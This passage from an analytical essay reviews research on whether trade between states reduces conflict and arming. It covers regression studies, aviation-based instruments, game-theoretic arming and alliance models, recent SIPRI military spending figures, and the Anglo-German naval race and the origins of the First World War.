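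This weakens the 2008 paper but does not refute it. Ito describes the failed estimates but does not publish them, and his own data run from 1976 to 2014, so it is unclear how much the original results would change on the original years. The comparisons of each pair of countries with itself over time do not depend on the faulty variable. But they cannot rule out that a worsening dispute reduced trade, which is the problem the instruments were meant to address.

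He also reran the main analysis without instruments. When he used trade from four years earlier, the lag used in the original study to reduce reverse causation, neither kind of openness had a significant effect. When he used trade from the same year, the estimates again had the expected signs. But same-year trade is the measure most exposed to reverse causation, since a dispute in March can reduce the trade figures for the whole year.

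Ito writes of the same-year result that a 1 per cent rise in bilateral openness goes with a 61.5 per cent fall in the probability of a dispute. That cannot be right, because a 5 per cent rise would then nearly eliminate disputes. He seems to have misread a coefficient of −0.615 from a logistic model that uses the logarithm of openness. In such a model, a 1 per cent rise in openness lowers the odds of a dispute by about 0.6 per cent (1.01 to the power −0.615 is about 0.994), and doubling openness lowers them by about 35 per cent.

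Even 35 per cent overstates the effect for most pairs of countries. The same equation lets the effect of trade vary with distance, so the coefficient of −0.615 applies only where the distance term is zero. If that term is the logarithm of kilometres, the usual choice, it is zero for two countries 1 km apart. At 1,000 km the coefficient shrinks to about −0.06, and doubling trade lowers the odds by only 4 per cent. On the same assumption, multilateral openness is harmful up to about 170 km and beneficial beyond that. This is closer to what Lee and Pyun found, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish the exact distance at which the effect reverses.

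### Democracies and autocracies

In his own preferred model, Ito instead records which state acted against which, because Russia, for example, is much more likely to use force against Ukraine than the reverse. He also uses fixed effects for each pair of countries, as Green and his co-authors did, and adds a separate constant for each country in each year. These constants remove anything that affects a country's relations with all its partners at once, such as a recession or a new government.

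Among the 267,344 observations in his table of disputes, 1,178 are disputes, a rate of 0.44 per cent. In about a fifth of these the state concerned took no military action, and only 90 reached the level of war. Since his preferred model is linear, its coefficients convert directly into changes in that yearly risk:

| Pair | Change in yearly risk if trade doubles, in percentage points | Change relative to the average risk of 0.44 per cent |
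|---|---|---|
| **Two democracies** | −0.034 | −8% |
| **Democracy and autocracy** | −0.008 | −2% |
| **Democracy and hybrid regime** | −0.007 | −2% |
| **Two hybrid regimes** | +0.003 | +1% |
| **Autocracy and hybrid regime** | +0.009 | +2% |
| **Two autocracies** | +0.009 | +2% |

He directly tests whether the effect differs from zero only for pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies. The effect for democracies clearly differs from zero, but the effect for autocracies cannot be distinguished from it. The percentages in the last column are rough because the risk for each type of pair may differ from the average. If two democracies start with a risk below 0.44 per cent, trade reduces it by more than 8 per cent.

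Ito attributes the pattern to elections. Firms and consumers who would lose from war with an important customer can vote out a democratic government that ignores them, but Chinese leaders cannot be voted out. This explanation, the domestic-interests version of the commercial peace, makes trade a less promising way to stop arms races, because most have not been between two democracies. For a democracy facing an autocracy, doubling trade for forty years would lower the total risk of a dispute by about a third of one percentage point.

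The pattern held in several checks. Leaving out oil and natural gas, which states sometimes fight over, changed little. When he included trade from the two previous years, the effect on disputes of all kinds came almost entirely from trade one year earlier. This timing makes it less likely that the pattern arose simply because disputes reduced trade, though traders cutting back because they expected a dispute could produce the same result.

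He also replaced total trade with a supply-chain measure, the extent to which each country uses the other's products to make its own exports. A carmaker that depends on one foreign supplier for a gearbox cannot replace it in a week, so breaking these ties should cost more than losing an ordinary customer. For two democracies, doubling the supply-chain measure relative to GDP was associated with a drop of about 0.12 percentage points in the yearly risk, more than three times the drop for total trade. For two autocracies, he found no significant effect on disputes overall and only weak evidence of an effect on uses of force and wars. Wesseler (2024), who measures dependence by how much a partner contributes to a country's real wages through such production networks, likewise finds that dependent pairs have fewer disputes and impose fewer sanctions on each other. He presents this as an association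 and does not separate democracies from autocracies.

Ito's test of the concentration index found the sharpest difference between democracies and autocracies. Democracies that depended heavily on a partner, in the sense Yakovlev and Spleen proposed, were less likely to act against it. In his figures, the more an autocracy depended on a partner, the more likely it was to start or join a dispute with it, although Ito describes this as weaker restraint rather than a reversal. A government that fears pressure from its main supplier may prefer to act first, but nothing in the data shows that this was the reason.

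### Cheaper air freight as an experiment

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, looked for a better instrument for trade and used improvements in aviation, studying pairs of countries worldwide from 1962 to 2014. Feyrer (2009), in *Trade and Income*, had already used this idea to study whether trade makes countries richer. As aircraft improved, the share of world trade that went by air grew. This helped pairs whose ships had to sail around a continent much more than pairs joined by a short, direct sea route. Geography fixes both the air and sea routes, and aircraft improved for everyone at roughly the same time, so the extra trade should not reflect how well a particular pair got on.

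Goods sent by sea from Lithuania to Iraq travel about 14,000 km, from the Baltic through the Suez Canal to the Persian Gulf. The distance by air is under 3,000 km. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route along the coast. If trade prevents conflict, cheaper flying should have made pairs like Lithuania and Iraq more peaceful relative to pairs like Germany and Norway.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more trade made conflicts both less likely and less intense. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a policy summary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that doubling trade between two countries reduces their probability of conflict by roughly 30 per cent. The summary is not an independent assessment, because Christopher Meissner, one of the four economists behind the estimate, co-wrote it.

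If the average risk is again 0.44 per cent, a 30 per cent reduction is about 0.13 percentage points. That is four times what Ito found for two democracies and about sixteen times what he found for a democracy and an autocracy. Estimates that use instruments are often larger than ordinary ones, sometimes for reasons that don't make them invalid. Errors in trade statistics pull ordinary estimates towards zero. An instrument also measures the effect only for pairs of countries whose trade responded to it, here those with long sea routes, and trade may matter more to them. But a gap this wide could also mean that aviation reduced conflict in some way other than through trade.

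The two studies' findings on Asia also conflict. According to CSIS, trade reduced the risk of conflict most in East and Southeast Asia, with China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines ranked highest. China was an autocracy throughout the period, and Myanmar was under military rule for most of it. If trade restrained mainly democracies, neither should rank near the top. But if the researchers applied one average effect to all these countries, the ranking may only reflect how fast each country's trade grew, and would not be evidence that trade restrained autocracies as much as other countries.

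CSIS also argues that broad efforts to reduce economic integration will, on average, make conflict more likely. The estimate supports this for a single pair of countries, but not for a country that trades less with everybody, because doubling trade with one partner is different from doubling it with all of them. By Martin and colleagues' account, a general retreat from world trade would leave neighbours more dependent on each other, which might make them more careful.

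### Do aircraft affect conflict in other ways?

Aircraft carry people as well as freight. Cheaper flights bring tourists, students, migrants and diplomats, any of whom might improve relations between two countries even if trade did not increase. If they did, the estimate would overstate how much trade promotes peace. Military aviation could bias the estimate in the other direction. Some of the technology that made long-haul freight cheaper also helped air forces move troops and weapons over long distances, which may have made distant clashes easier to start.

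The opening of Soviet airspace was supposed to provide a separate check. Until the mid-1980s, most airliners between Western Europe and East Asia had to go around the Soviet Union. From 1985 the Soviet government let more of them cross it, flight paths shortened abruptly, and trade between the affected countries jumped. CSIS reports the same result from this episode and describes the two methods as independent.

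The two results are not fully independent, because both rely on faster flights, and personal contact could explain both. Soderlund (2020) used old airline timetables to study the Soviet episode in detail and tested whether business travel was responsible for the growth in trade. Trade rose even in goods that companies do not normally send by air, which suggests that the flights mattered largely because people could meet. Meetings between buyers and sellers are connected to trade, but the same flights probably also carried other people, whose contact could have affected the results independently of trade.

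Soderlund attributes the opening of Soviet airspace partly to Moscow's turn towards the West at the end of the Cold War, and partly to the foreign currency it could earn from air traffic fees. The political change that shortened flights was therefore also improving relations between many of the affected countries. Comparing country pairs whose routes shortened a lot with pairs whose routes barely changed removes some of this problem, but it doesn't account for a thaw that affected Europe and East Asia more than other regions. Western Europe and East Asia are also so far apart that few of their governments had anything to fight about.

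Trade may also reduce conflict by raising national income. Feyrer used air routes because he expected them to raise incomes through trade, and richer countries may fight less for reasons unrelated to their dependence on a particular partner. Trade would still be a cause of the peace, but the mechanism would be closer to Gartzke's capitalist peace than to the opportunity cost of losing a customer. A government could then get the same benefit by trading with countries other than its rival.

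*International Friends and Enemies* (Kleinman, Liu and Redding, 2020) uses the falling cost of air travel and China's entry into the world economy to test whether countries align politically with the trading partners they depend on. Wesseler uses an instrument based on air and sea distances and finds that larger gains from trade lead to greater political alignment. If that is right, trade might end a rivalry by changing what governments want, which would do more to stop an arms race than making war expensive. But a weaker state might equally be adjusting its policy to please a partner it dares not offend, as Hirschman feared. Personal contact through air travel could also explain the alignment, just as it could explain peace.

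### From small disputes to great-power rivals

The catalogue of disputes stops in 2014, so none of these estimates covers Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine or the recent restrictions on trade between the United States and China. The estimates are also limited evidence about war between great powers. Martin and colleagues' data include the Korean War, in which China fought the United States, but no two great powers went to war between 1962 and 2014. Nuclear weapons may explain that better than trade does. Applying the 30 per cent figure to a war between the United States and China assumes that what restrains two middling states in a border clash also restrains two nuclear powers competing for military advantage.

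Feng and colleagues come closest to measuring arming when they test the effect of trade on strategic rivalries, in which governments regard each other as competitors and threatening enemies. According to CSIS, more trade made such a rivalry significantly less likely. This is more relevant to arms races than any count of border incidents, because governments that do not feel threatened by each other have less reason to arm against each other. But the data do not record how many missiles either side built, and a government can stop calling a neighbour an enemy years before it cuts the forces it raised against that neighbour.

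## Whether trading states arm less

A government can spend more on weapons every year while its risk of war falls. Two rivals that could each ruin the other may never fight, but both have to keep buying weapons to maintain that threat, and the gains from trade can help pay for them. However, if trade makes war less likely, a finance minister has a better case for cutting the defence budget, and a rival that notices the cut has less reason to arm. Finding out whether peace comes with more weapons or fewer requires theory and evidence about arming, and economists have produced much less of both than they have about war.

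### How trade with a rival could reduce arming

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) point out in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* that the usual argument about the opportunity cost of war leaves out the decision to arm. Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, starts with that decision.

Two countries each hold part of a resource, such as land or oil, and claim the other's part. Each turns some of its holding into arms, and the rest goes into a disputed pool. They then settle or fight. If they settle, they divide the pool in proportion to their arms, so a country with 60 per cent of the arms gets 60 per cent of the pool. Each then makes a different product from its share, and they trade. If they fight, the country with 60 per cent of the arms has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole pool, but war may destroy part of the resource and ends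 trade for good.

All this happens twice. The loser of a war in the first period drops out, so the winner doesn't have to arm in the second. Countries that settled must arm and bargain again, because neither can commit to a future division.

Weapons are therefore useful even in peace, as they were in the bargaining model. Trade makes them less useful by changing prices. Suppose A builds more weapons and gets a larger share of the land in the settlement. B then produces less of the product A buys, so its price rises, while A has more of its own product to sell, so that price falls. Both changes reduce A's gain. The reduction is large if the two products are very different and small if buyers can easily replace one with the other, that is, if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is high.

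If the two countries are about the same size and R is the whole resource, each builds

G = θR / (2(1 + θ)), where θ = 1 − 1/σ

The table applies the model's formulas to two equal countries that share a resource of 100 and value both periods equally. The last column shows the smallest share of the resource that war must destroy for neither country to gain by breaking the peace.

| σ | Gain in consumption from trade | Arms built by each country | Destruction needed to keep the peace |
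|---|---|---|---|
| **No gains from trade** | 0% | 25 | 40% |
| **5** | 19% | 22 | 26% |
| **3** | 41% | 20 | 9% |
| **2** | 100% | 17 or 0 | 0% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, this mechanism would lower the payoff from arming alone without a government to detect or punish it. But the reduction in arms is modest. When trade raises consumption by 19 per cent, which is a lot for trade with a single country, each side builds 22 units of arms instead of 25.

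Trade does more to prevent war than to reduce arming. Without trade, two equal rivals in the model stay at peace only if war would destroy at least 40 per cent of the resource. With trade and σ at 5, that threshold falls to 26 per cent. A nuclear war would presumably destroy more than 40 per cent, so in the model peace between nuclear powers is stable even without trade, and trade affects only how heavily armed they are.

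Peace without arms is possible only when σ is 2 or less and the two countries are similar enough in size. At σ = 2, two equal countries that trade and build no weapons each consume 100. If one built a token force and seized the whole pool, it would also consume 100, since it would have nobody left to trade with. So trade with the rival must at least double a country's consumption before both can safely go without weapons. It is hard to think of two modern rivals that meet this condition. Even when peace without arms is possible, armed peace remains a second possible outcome, because a country that expects its rival to arm will arm too.

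Peace is most expensive between equal rivals. A small country can't afford many weapons, so its larger neighbour doesn't need many either. Equal rivals push each other to buy more arms, which gives each a stronger reason to fight once and be rid of the expense. Kant made a similar point about rulers who attack to escape the cost of an armed peace. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that when war destroys little and the gains from trade are small, peace holds only between countries of clearly unequal size. Differences in productivity make peace less stable, because the country with better technology gains more from winning a war than from settling.

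An armed peace may even lead countries to build more weapons over time than a war would. In the example, two equal countries that expect to fight each put all their resources, 50, into arms, but only once. Two that settle and trade, with σ at 5, each build 22 in the first period and 22 in the second, for a total of 44. A third period at that rate would take each past 50.

The sizes in this example depend on extreme assumptions, above all that the two countries can fight over everything they haven't spent on arms and that the loser of a war never recovers. The model also has no arms race, in the sense of a build-up that grows from year to year. Each country chooses its arms once per period, and under a settlement it chooses the same amount in both periods. At most, the model gives a reason to expect trading rivals to arm at a lower level.

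### Trade with friends

The effect of trade on arming can depend on the trading partner. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020), in *Arming in the Global Economy*, find that trade between two adversaries reduces each one's incentive to arm for any given level of the other's arms. In a 2019 version of the paper, they report that if the adversaries trade only with a friendly third country, both have more reason to arm. One explanation is that taking an enemy's land can make the enemy's goods scarcer and more expensive, which discourages a country that buys those goods. If it buys from a friend instead, this price effect is weaker or missing. A country that seizes an oilfield, for example, can sell the oil to its friend and buy the friend's machines.

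They tested this on data from the years around the end of the Cold War and call the results consistent with the theory. The theory is hard to test on those years because the collapse of the Soviet bloc both opened trade between former enemies and cut military budgets. Trade would therefore have risen as military spending fell even if neither had affected the other.

In the 2025 paper, opening trade with a neutral country still raises arming, but it can make the armed peace more stable because both rivals have more to lose from war. This result depends on the assumption that war also cuts off all trade with the neutral country, for which the evidence is poor. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, cites a study by Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor covering 1870 to 1997, in which war reduced trade between the belligerents by 85 per cent but their trade with neutral countries by only 12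 per cent. Garfinkel and Syropoulos accept Martin and colleagues' argument that trade that continues during a war tends to undermine the peace, and they suggest that the neutral country could prevent this by threatening sanctions.

Trade can also pay for weapons. Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe a 2022 model in which two countries trade now and may fight later. The smaller country gains relatively more from trade and spends so much of the gain on arms that its richer rival may prefer not to trade.

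### Peace among armed allies

Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, take each country's armed strength as given and ask which patterns of alliances can prevent war. A country is vulnerable if an aggressor and some of the aggressor's allies can together defeat it and whichever of its own allies have not joined the attack. A network of alliances is stable against war if no country is vulnerable, no two countries could make another country vulnerable by forming a new alliance, and no country could drop an alliance and still be safe. The last condition is included because Jackson and Nei assume that alliances are a burden to maintain, so no country keeps one it doesn't need.

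Almost no network meets all three conditions. If three countries, A, B and C, are equally strong and defenders have no advantage, two can always defeat the third. When none are allied, any two can join up against the other. When only A and B are allied, they can attack C. When all three are allied, A and B can still turn on C, whose only allies are the two attacking it. If defence is instead so strong that one country can hold off two, every country is safe, but alliances serve no purpose and the countries drop them.

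The general proof shows that a country's enemies can recruit any ally it needs for protection. Suppose country I keeps an alliance with K because a group led by J could otherwise defeat it. I is currently safe, so K cannot already be J's ally, or J would have brought K into the attack. But J and K are free to form an alliance. Once they do, K changes sides, and I loses its protector while the attackers remain at least as strong as before. No network without trade is therefore stable outside the special case in which the weakest country can hold off the two strongest.

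Trade changes this in two ways. Because links are profitable, countries keep more of them than they need for defence, so each has many partners who might come to its aid. Countries also hesitate to attack a partner whose trade they would lose. Jackson and Nei analyse a simplified version in which all countries are alike and each wants d trading partners. They show that any network in which every country has d partners is stable if the lost trade is worth more than the spoils and a defender's forces count for at least (d + 1)/(d − 1) times an attacker's. The defence must therefore be at least twice as effective as the attack when each country has three partners, but only 22 per cent more effective when each has ten.

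They compare this with the record since the early nineteenth century. Wars per pair of countries per year fell from 0.00056 between 1820 and 1959 to 0.00005 between 1960 and 2000. The average country had 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. Alliances also last longer. Before 1950, an alliance had about a 70 per cent chance of still existing five years later, and since then the chance has been about 95 per cent.

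Part of the elevenfold drop in wars per pair of states comes from the growing number of states, which raised the number of pairs in Jackson and Nei's data from about 2,800 in 1950 to about 18,300 in 2003. They also report that wars per country fell by two-thirds, from 0.012 to 0.004 a year. For military disputes of all kinds, the rate per pair only halved.

Timing is a more serious problem for their explanation. By their own figures, the world exported goods worth 11.9 per cent of its GDP in 1913, 7.1 per cent in 1950 and 11.7 per cent in 1973. Splitting the comparison at 1950 instead of 1960 gives an equally steep drop in wars per pair. So the long peace began when trade was a much smaller share of GDP than on the eve of the First World War, and that share did not clearly pass its 1913 level for more than twenty years.

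Nuclear weapons fit those dates better. Jackson and Nei reply that their proof already allows for nuclear weapons, because it holds for any differences in countries' strength and any advantage of defence. In the model, nuclear weapons alone could keep the peace only if every country had them, and then there would be no alliances. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many of these live in peace and belong to lasting alliances.

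That argument is valid within the model, which assumes that any ally will change sides when it can profit. West Germany relied on American protection throughout the Cold War, and the United States had reasons besides trade not to join a Soviet attack on it. Shared ideology, fear of a stronger Soviet Union, or fear of nuclear retaliation would each have been enough. Jackson and Nei allow for this when they write that stability requires trade or some other consideration.

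Their regressions are also inconclusive. Among pairs of countries within 1,000 km of each other between 1950 and 2000, those that traded more had fewer wars, but war also reduces trade while it lasts. When they counted only the first year of each war and allowed for correlation between observations of the same pair, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

All of this evidence concerns wars rather than levels of arms. The peace that Jackson and Nei describe depends on dense alliances among armed states, and a country that disarmed alone could become a target. Peace in their theory doesn't require a particular overall level of arms. If every country doubled or halved its forces and the advantage of defence stayed the same, the relative strength of attackers and defenders wouldn't change. Trading allies could therefore cut their forces in proportion without upsetting the balance,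 but nothing in the model would lead them to do so.

### Trade and military budgets

Few studies compare trade with arming directly. In *Political Limits to Globalization*, Acemoglu and Yared (2010) measured militarism over the previous 20 years by military spending and the size of the armed forces. Trade grew more slowly in countries where these rose more. Trade between two countries also grew more slowly if both had become more militarised, even after allowing for each country's own trend.

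That is what we would expect if trade led governments to arm less, but Acemoglu and Yared interpret it the other way round, treating trade policy as a political choice and militarism as a threat to it. A government that sees its neighbour as an enemy may buy tanks and raise tariffs in the same year, and in that case more trade would not have stopped it buying tanks.

Thoenig plots world trade and military spending since 1960, each as a share of GDP, and finds that they have moved in opposite directions. He considers this more favourable to the liberal view than the record of conflicts is, but warns that it is only a correlation. Because the figures combine all countries, the end of the Cold War alone could account for much of the pattern.

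Measuring arms as a share of GDP can also hide a military buildup. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), China spent an estimated 1.7 per cent of its GDP on its military in both 2016 and 2025, but its military spending rose by 62 per cent in real terms over that period. China's neighbours have to plan against its ships and missiles, whatever share of GDP they represent. Since trade tends to raise GDP, it can lower the military's share without any reduction in weapons.

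A national budget also doesn't show which country the weapons are meant to counter. India's spending rose by 39 per cent in real terms over the same decade and Pakistan's by 19 per cent, but India also prepares for a conflict with China. To find out whether trade slows an arms race, a researcher would have to know how much of each country's spending responds to the other, and nobody publishes that figure. The researcher would also need a change in trade between the two that had nothing to do with their relations, which cheaper air freight might provide.

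### The current build-up

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, the highest figure SIPRI has recorded. It has risen for eleven years in a row and by 41 per cent in real terms since 2016. As a share of world GDP, it rose from 2.2 per cent in 2016 to 2.5 per cent in 2025, the highest level since 2009 according to SIPRI. The increase in 2025 was only 2.9 per cent, mainly because the United States approved no new money for military aid to Ukraine and total US military spending fell by 7.5 per cent. Spending in the rest of the world grew by 9.2 per cent.

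This build-up started from a high level of trade. By Jackson and Nei's figures, exports were 25 per cent of world GDP in 2012, more than twice the share in 1913. Japan and Taiwan both trade heavily with China and are arming with China in mind. Japan's military spending rose by 61 per cent between 2016 and 2025. Taiwan's rose by 14 per cent in 2025 alone, its largest increase since at least 1988. Trade on that scale did not stop them from arming, though these figures don't show whether they would have armed faster with less trade.

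Europe's military spending has doubled since 2016, and Germany's has more than doubled. Most European countries trade more with each other than with anyone else, and they are arming because of Russia, not each other. Germany's military budget can grow by 24 per cent in a year without France treating it as a threat, which no French government could have done in 1913 or 1935.

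## Britain and Germany before 1914

In the years before the First World War, Britain and Germany raced to build battleships while remaining among each other's best customers. Critics of the idea that trade prevents war often cite the two countries because so much trade did not stop them from fighting. But the naval race slowed about two years before the war began, so the case can also show whether trade helped to slow it.

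### The naval race

Kaiser Wilhelm II put Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz in charge of Germany's naval office in 1897, and in March 1898 the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed his first Navy Law, which provided for a fleet with 19 high-seas battleships. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, puts the cost at 58 million marks a year for seven years, or nearly £3 million a year at the time. A second law in 1900 doubled the planned fleet. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three British ones, which would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. He expected this threat to make Britain accept Germany as an equal empire, which in the bargaining model means getting a better deal without a war.

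Britain was slow to respond to Germany's naval buildup. Its planners worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906, and some historians of the Royal Navy still think that others have exaggerated the German threat's influence on British policy. If an arms race requires both sides to respond to each other, this one lasted only from about 1908 to 1912, although Germany had been building warships against Britain for a decade before that.

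In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much more powerful than its predecessors that it devalued all of them, including Britain's own large stock. Germany could now compete in a class of ship in which Britain had only a short lead. Its Navy Law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the law of 1908 raised that to four a year for the next four years.

The naval estimates of 1908 surprised and divided the British Cabinet, according to the Churchill Archives Centre. In 1909, ministers argued over whether to order four new dreadnoughts or six. After a public outcry over reports that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme, they settled on eight. British naval spending rose from about £32 million in 1908–09 to nearly £49 million in 1913–14, when Germany was spending roughly £23 million. Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers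 in service or under construction, while Germany had 26, four short of the 30 that Tirpitz's ratio would have required.

### The trade between them

Crisis Group's *Does Globalization Cause War?* (2015) points out that Anglo-German trade thrived right up to the war. In *Trading on Preconceptions*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) calculate that in 1913 Britain did 10 per cent of its trade with Germany, and Germany did 11.8 per cent of its trade with Britain. They also cite estimates that total trade was 43.5 per cent of GDP in Britain and 38.3 per cent in Germany. Multiplying these figures puts trade between the two at about 4.5 per cent of GDP for each country, so they depended on each other roughly equally.

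The gain from that trade was much smaller than its volume. If half of it was imports, and buyers could switch suppliers as easily as in the earlier example of two neighbours, losing it would have reduced each country's real income by about 0.6 per cent. Britain was spending about 2 per cent of its national income on the navy alone. Germany stood to lose far more in a war, because the Royal Navy planned to blockade it and cut off much of its trade with the rest of the world.

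But building warships did not put any of this trade at risk. Britain kept its market open to German goods throughout the naval race. In terms of the club model from the first section, Germany benefited from the trade but had almost no chance of losing it by arming.

Trade also gave both countries a reason to want a strong navy. By 1900, imported food supplied 58 per cent of the calories eaten in Britain, so a rival fleet in the North Sea could threaten the country with hunger. Supporters of the German navy argued that an industrial nation could not leave its overseas trade at Britain's mercy. With less trade, both governments might have worried less about security at sea.

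### Why the race slackened

Britain could raise money more easily than Germany. The Liberal government taxed large incomes and land in its People's Budget of 1909, even though this caused a constitutional crisis. The German federal government relied mainly on customs duties and taxes on consumption, and its debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow resigned in July 1909 after the Reichstag rejected his proposal to extend the inheritance tax. 1914-1918-online concludes that Britain had won the race almost as soon as it started, and that clear-headed observers in both countries knew it at the time.

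Bülow's successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted an understanding with Britain, but Tirpitz blocked any agreement that limited his fleet. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, the Germans wanted a promise of British neutrality in return for building warships more slowly. Britain refused, and Germany went ahead with another navy bill.

Germany largely gave up the naval arms race because it needed the money for its army, and it competed harder on land instead. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905, and a growing number of critics in Germany argued that it should put land power first again. The German army law of 1913 added more than 130,000 men. France then lengthened military service from two years to three, and Russia planned a much larger army.

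The new race, on land, set Germany against Russia, an even bigger trading partner. Germany and Russia traded more than any other pair of countries among the 28 in Gartzke and Lupu's table. Russia did 45 per cent of its trade with Germany, and Germany did 13.5 per cent of its trade with Russia. If trade had slowed the naval race, it should have slowed the land race at least as much.

Trade may have prolonged the naval race. It helped make Britain rich enough to outbuild Germany, and import duties helped pay for the German fleet. The Agadir crisis of 1911 shows how economic pressure can prevent a war without slowing a build-up. French lenders withdrew their loans, and German financiers then called for calm. Gartzke and Lupu treat this as strong evidence that economic ties helped prevent war, but the historian they quote also lists the weakness of the German navy among the reasons Germany backed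 down. Tirpitz used Germany's humiliation to argue for the navy bill of 1912.

### What Norman Angell argued

Angell published his case as a pamphlet in 1909 and expanded it the next year into *The Great Illusion*. He argued that a war between Britain and Germany would bring the winner no profit, but he thought it could easily happen because most Europeans still believed that conquest was profitable. Goldstone writes in *Does Globalization Bring War or Peace?* that the book sold a million copies, but repeats the common misreading that Angell considered such a war "unthinkable".

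Norman Angell argued that if a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks and merchants who were owed money in London. Annexing a province would not enrich the conqueror's citizens either, because the farms and factories would still belong to the people who lived there. He also pointed out that investors paid 96 for Belgian 3 per cent government bonds but only 82 for the German equivalent, although Belgium could not have defended itself against Germany. Evidently they did not think a country needed a great army to keep its wealth safe.

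The war supported much of this argument, since it left the victors in Europe deep in debt. But conquest could still yield resources. German firms had financed iron mines in the French district of Longwy-Briey before 1914, and Germany occupied the district during the war and used its ore.

Angell was more cautious about disarmament than his reputation suggests. He said he would not cut the British war budget by a single pound while Europe's political beliefs stayed as they were. He expected disarmament to follow once governments on both sides stopped believing that conquest was worthwhile. Trade might lead them to change their minds, but he thought trade alone would not stop the arms race, and neither could one country that changed its mind before the others.

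### Did interdependence fail in 1914?

Within a few days in August 1914, Germany was at war with Russia, Britain and France, which together accounted for 32 per cent of its trade. This is evidence against the claim that heavy trade prevents war by making it too expensive.

Defenders of the commercial peace have several replies. Oneal and Russett argue that trade restrains democracies, and that Germany was not democratic enough. They also think that interdependence before 1914 was not deep enough to prevent a major war. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance adds, following Angell, that Europe's leaders misjudged both the value of their trade and the cost of a war. Trade could also make war less likely without making it impossible. But if defenders explain the First World War as bad luck, their theory isn't much use to a government deciding whether to rely on trade. Gartzke and Lupu, who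 defend the commercial peace, also reject that explanation.

In *The Tragedy of Liberalism* (2005), David Rowe argues that globalisation helped cause the First World War by limiting the force that states could raise. As trade made workers more productive, soldiers became more expensive, and governments found it harder to keep armies large enough to deter an attack. If Rowe is right, trade restrained arming to some degree but made Europe less safe by doing so.

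### The war that began in the Balkans

Gartzke and Lupu point out that the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which by then traded little with each other. They divide Europe into a closely connected group, made up of the Western powers and Russia, and a loosely connected group in the East. In 1913, a state in the first group did on average 10.3 per cent of its trade with each of the others, compared with 5 per cent in the second group.

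They then compare how the two groups behaved in crises after 1871. Britain and France came close to war over Siam in 1893 and over the upper Nile in 1898, but one of them gave way each time. France and Germany settled two crises over Morocco. In 1904 the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese warships, and Britain chose not to retaliate. In the East, by contrast, Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece, Russia and the Ottoman Empire fought a series of wars between 1876 and 1913.

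Austria-Hungary and Serbia once had closer ties. In 1906 Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock to punish Serbia for forming a customs union with Bulgaria and buying more from France. Serbia found other customers, and the trade that might have restrained both governments shrank. A state that restricts trade to punish another can lose its influence once the other finds new markets.

Alliances drew western Europe into the Balkan quarrel. When Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, Germany threatened Russia with war, and Russia made Serbia accept the annexation. Germany could conclude that Russia would back down again, but Russia had lost credibility with Serbia and could hardly give way a second time. In Gartzke and Lupu's account, the great powers then tied themselves more closely to their weaker allies to show resolve, which left decisions about war to the states with the least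 trade to lose. They believe that Europe might have avoided a general war if the East had been as integrated as the West, or if the Western powers had been less committed in the East.

This explains where the war started better than why it spread. Germany chose to promise Austria-Hungary its support in early July 1914, knowing that this could mean war with Russia. Italy, which belonged to the same alliance, stayed out. Another weakness is that the stakes differed between the crises being compared. France could give up a fort on the Nile without endangering itself, but Austria-Hungary's leaders thought that Slav nationalism might break up their state. Russia, which Gartzke and Lupu place in both groups, avoided war with Britain and fought the Ottomans, as we would expect if the stakes mattered more than the trade.

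Their evidence also concerns wars rather than arms. They note that France and Germany kept the peace for more than forty years after 1871 while each maintained detailed plans for invading the other. If trade prevented a war between the two countries in that time, it did not stop them from preparing for one.

### Cheap transport and high tariffs

Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney doubt that anyone had properly tried to secure peace through commerce before 1914. In *The Achilles' Heel of Liberal IR Theory?* (2007), they distinguish the amount of trade from the freedom to trade. Steamships and railways had made transport so cheap that trade grew even where governments raised tariffs. Among the countries they studied, those with high tariffs traded only slightly less than the others.

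They expect freedom to trade to matter more than the volume of trade because of domestic politics. Exporters who can compete without state help have reason to want peace, while producers who need protection from foreign rivals gain when relations with those rivals are bad. High tariffs suggest that protected producers have influence over the government, however much the country trades. Prussian landowners, who relied on state support to sell their grain in western Russia, backed a hard line against Russia in the months before the war.

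McDonald and Sweeney tested this on 32 states between 1865 and 1914 and found that those with lower tariffs took part in fewer military disputes. Barbieri, who measured the amount of trade between 1870 and 1938, found that extensive trade ties were associated with more disputes. The distinction between low tariffs and high trade could therefore help to explain why evidence from this period seems to count against the idea that trade promotes peace. Gartzke and Lupu object that protection is closely tied to the forces that pushed states towards war. High tariffs may therefore have been a symptom of hostility rather than a cause. McDonald and Sweeney tried to allow for this but concede that they may not have fully succeeded.

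Their explanation fits Germany and Russia much better than it fits the naval race. Britain had almost no protective tariffs, but free trade did not stop it from ordering eight dreadnoughts in a single year once it felt threatened.

### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) focuses on the trade states expected in the future, whereas all the writers above focus on how much or how freely states traded. Like realists, Copeland assumes that governments mainly want security, but he adds that security depends on commercial strength. If a state that relies on foreign markets and materials expects to go on trading, it has good reason to keep the peace. If it expects to be cut off, the same dependence makes it vulnerable, and it may go to war before the loss of trade weakens it.

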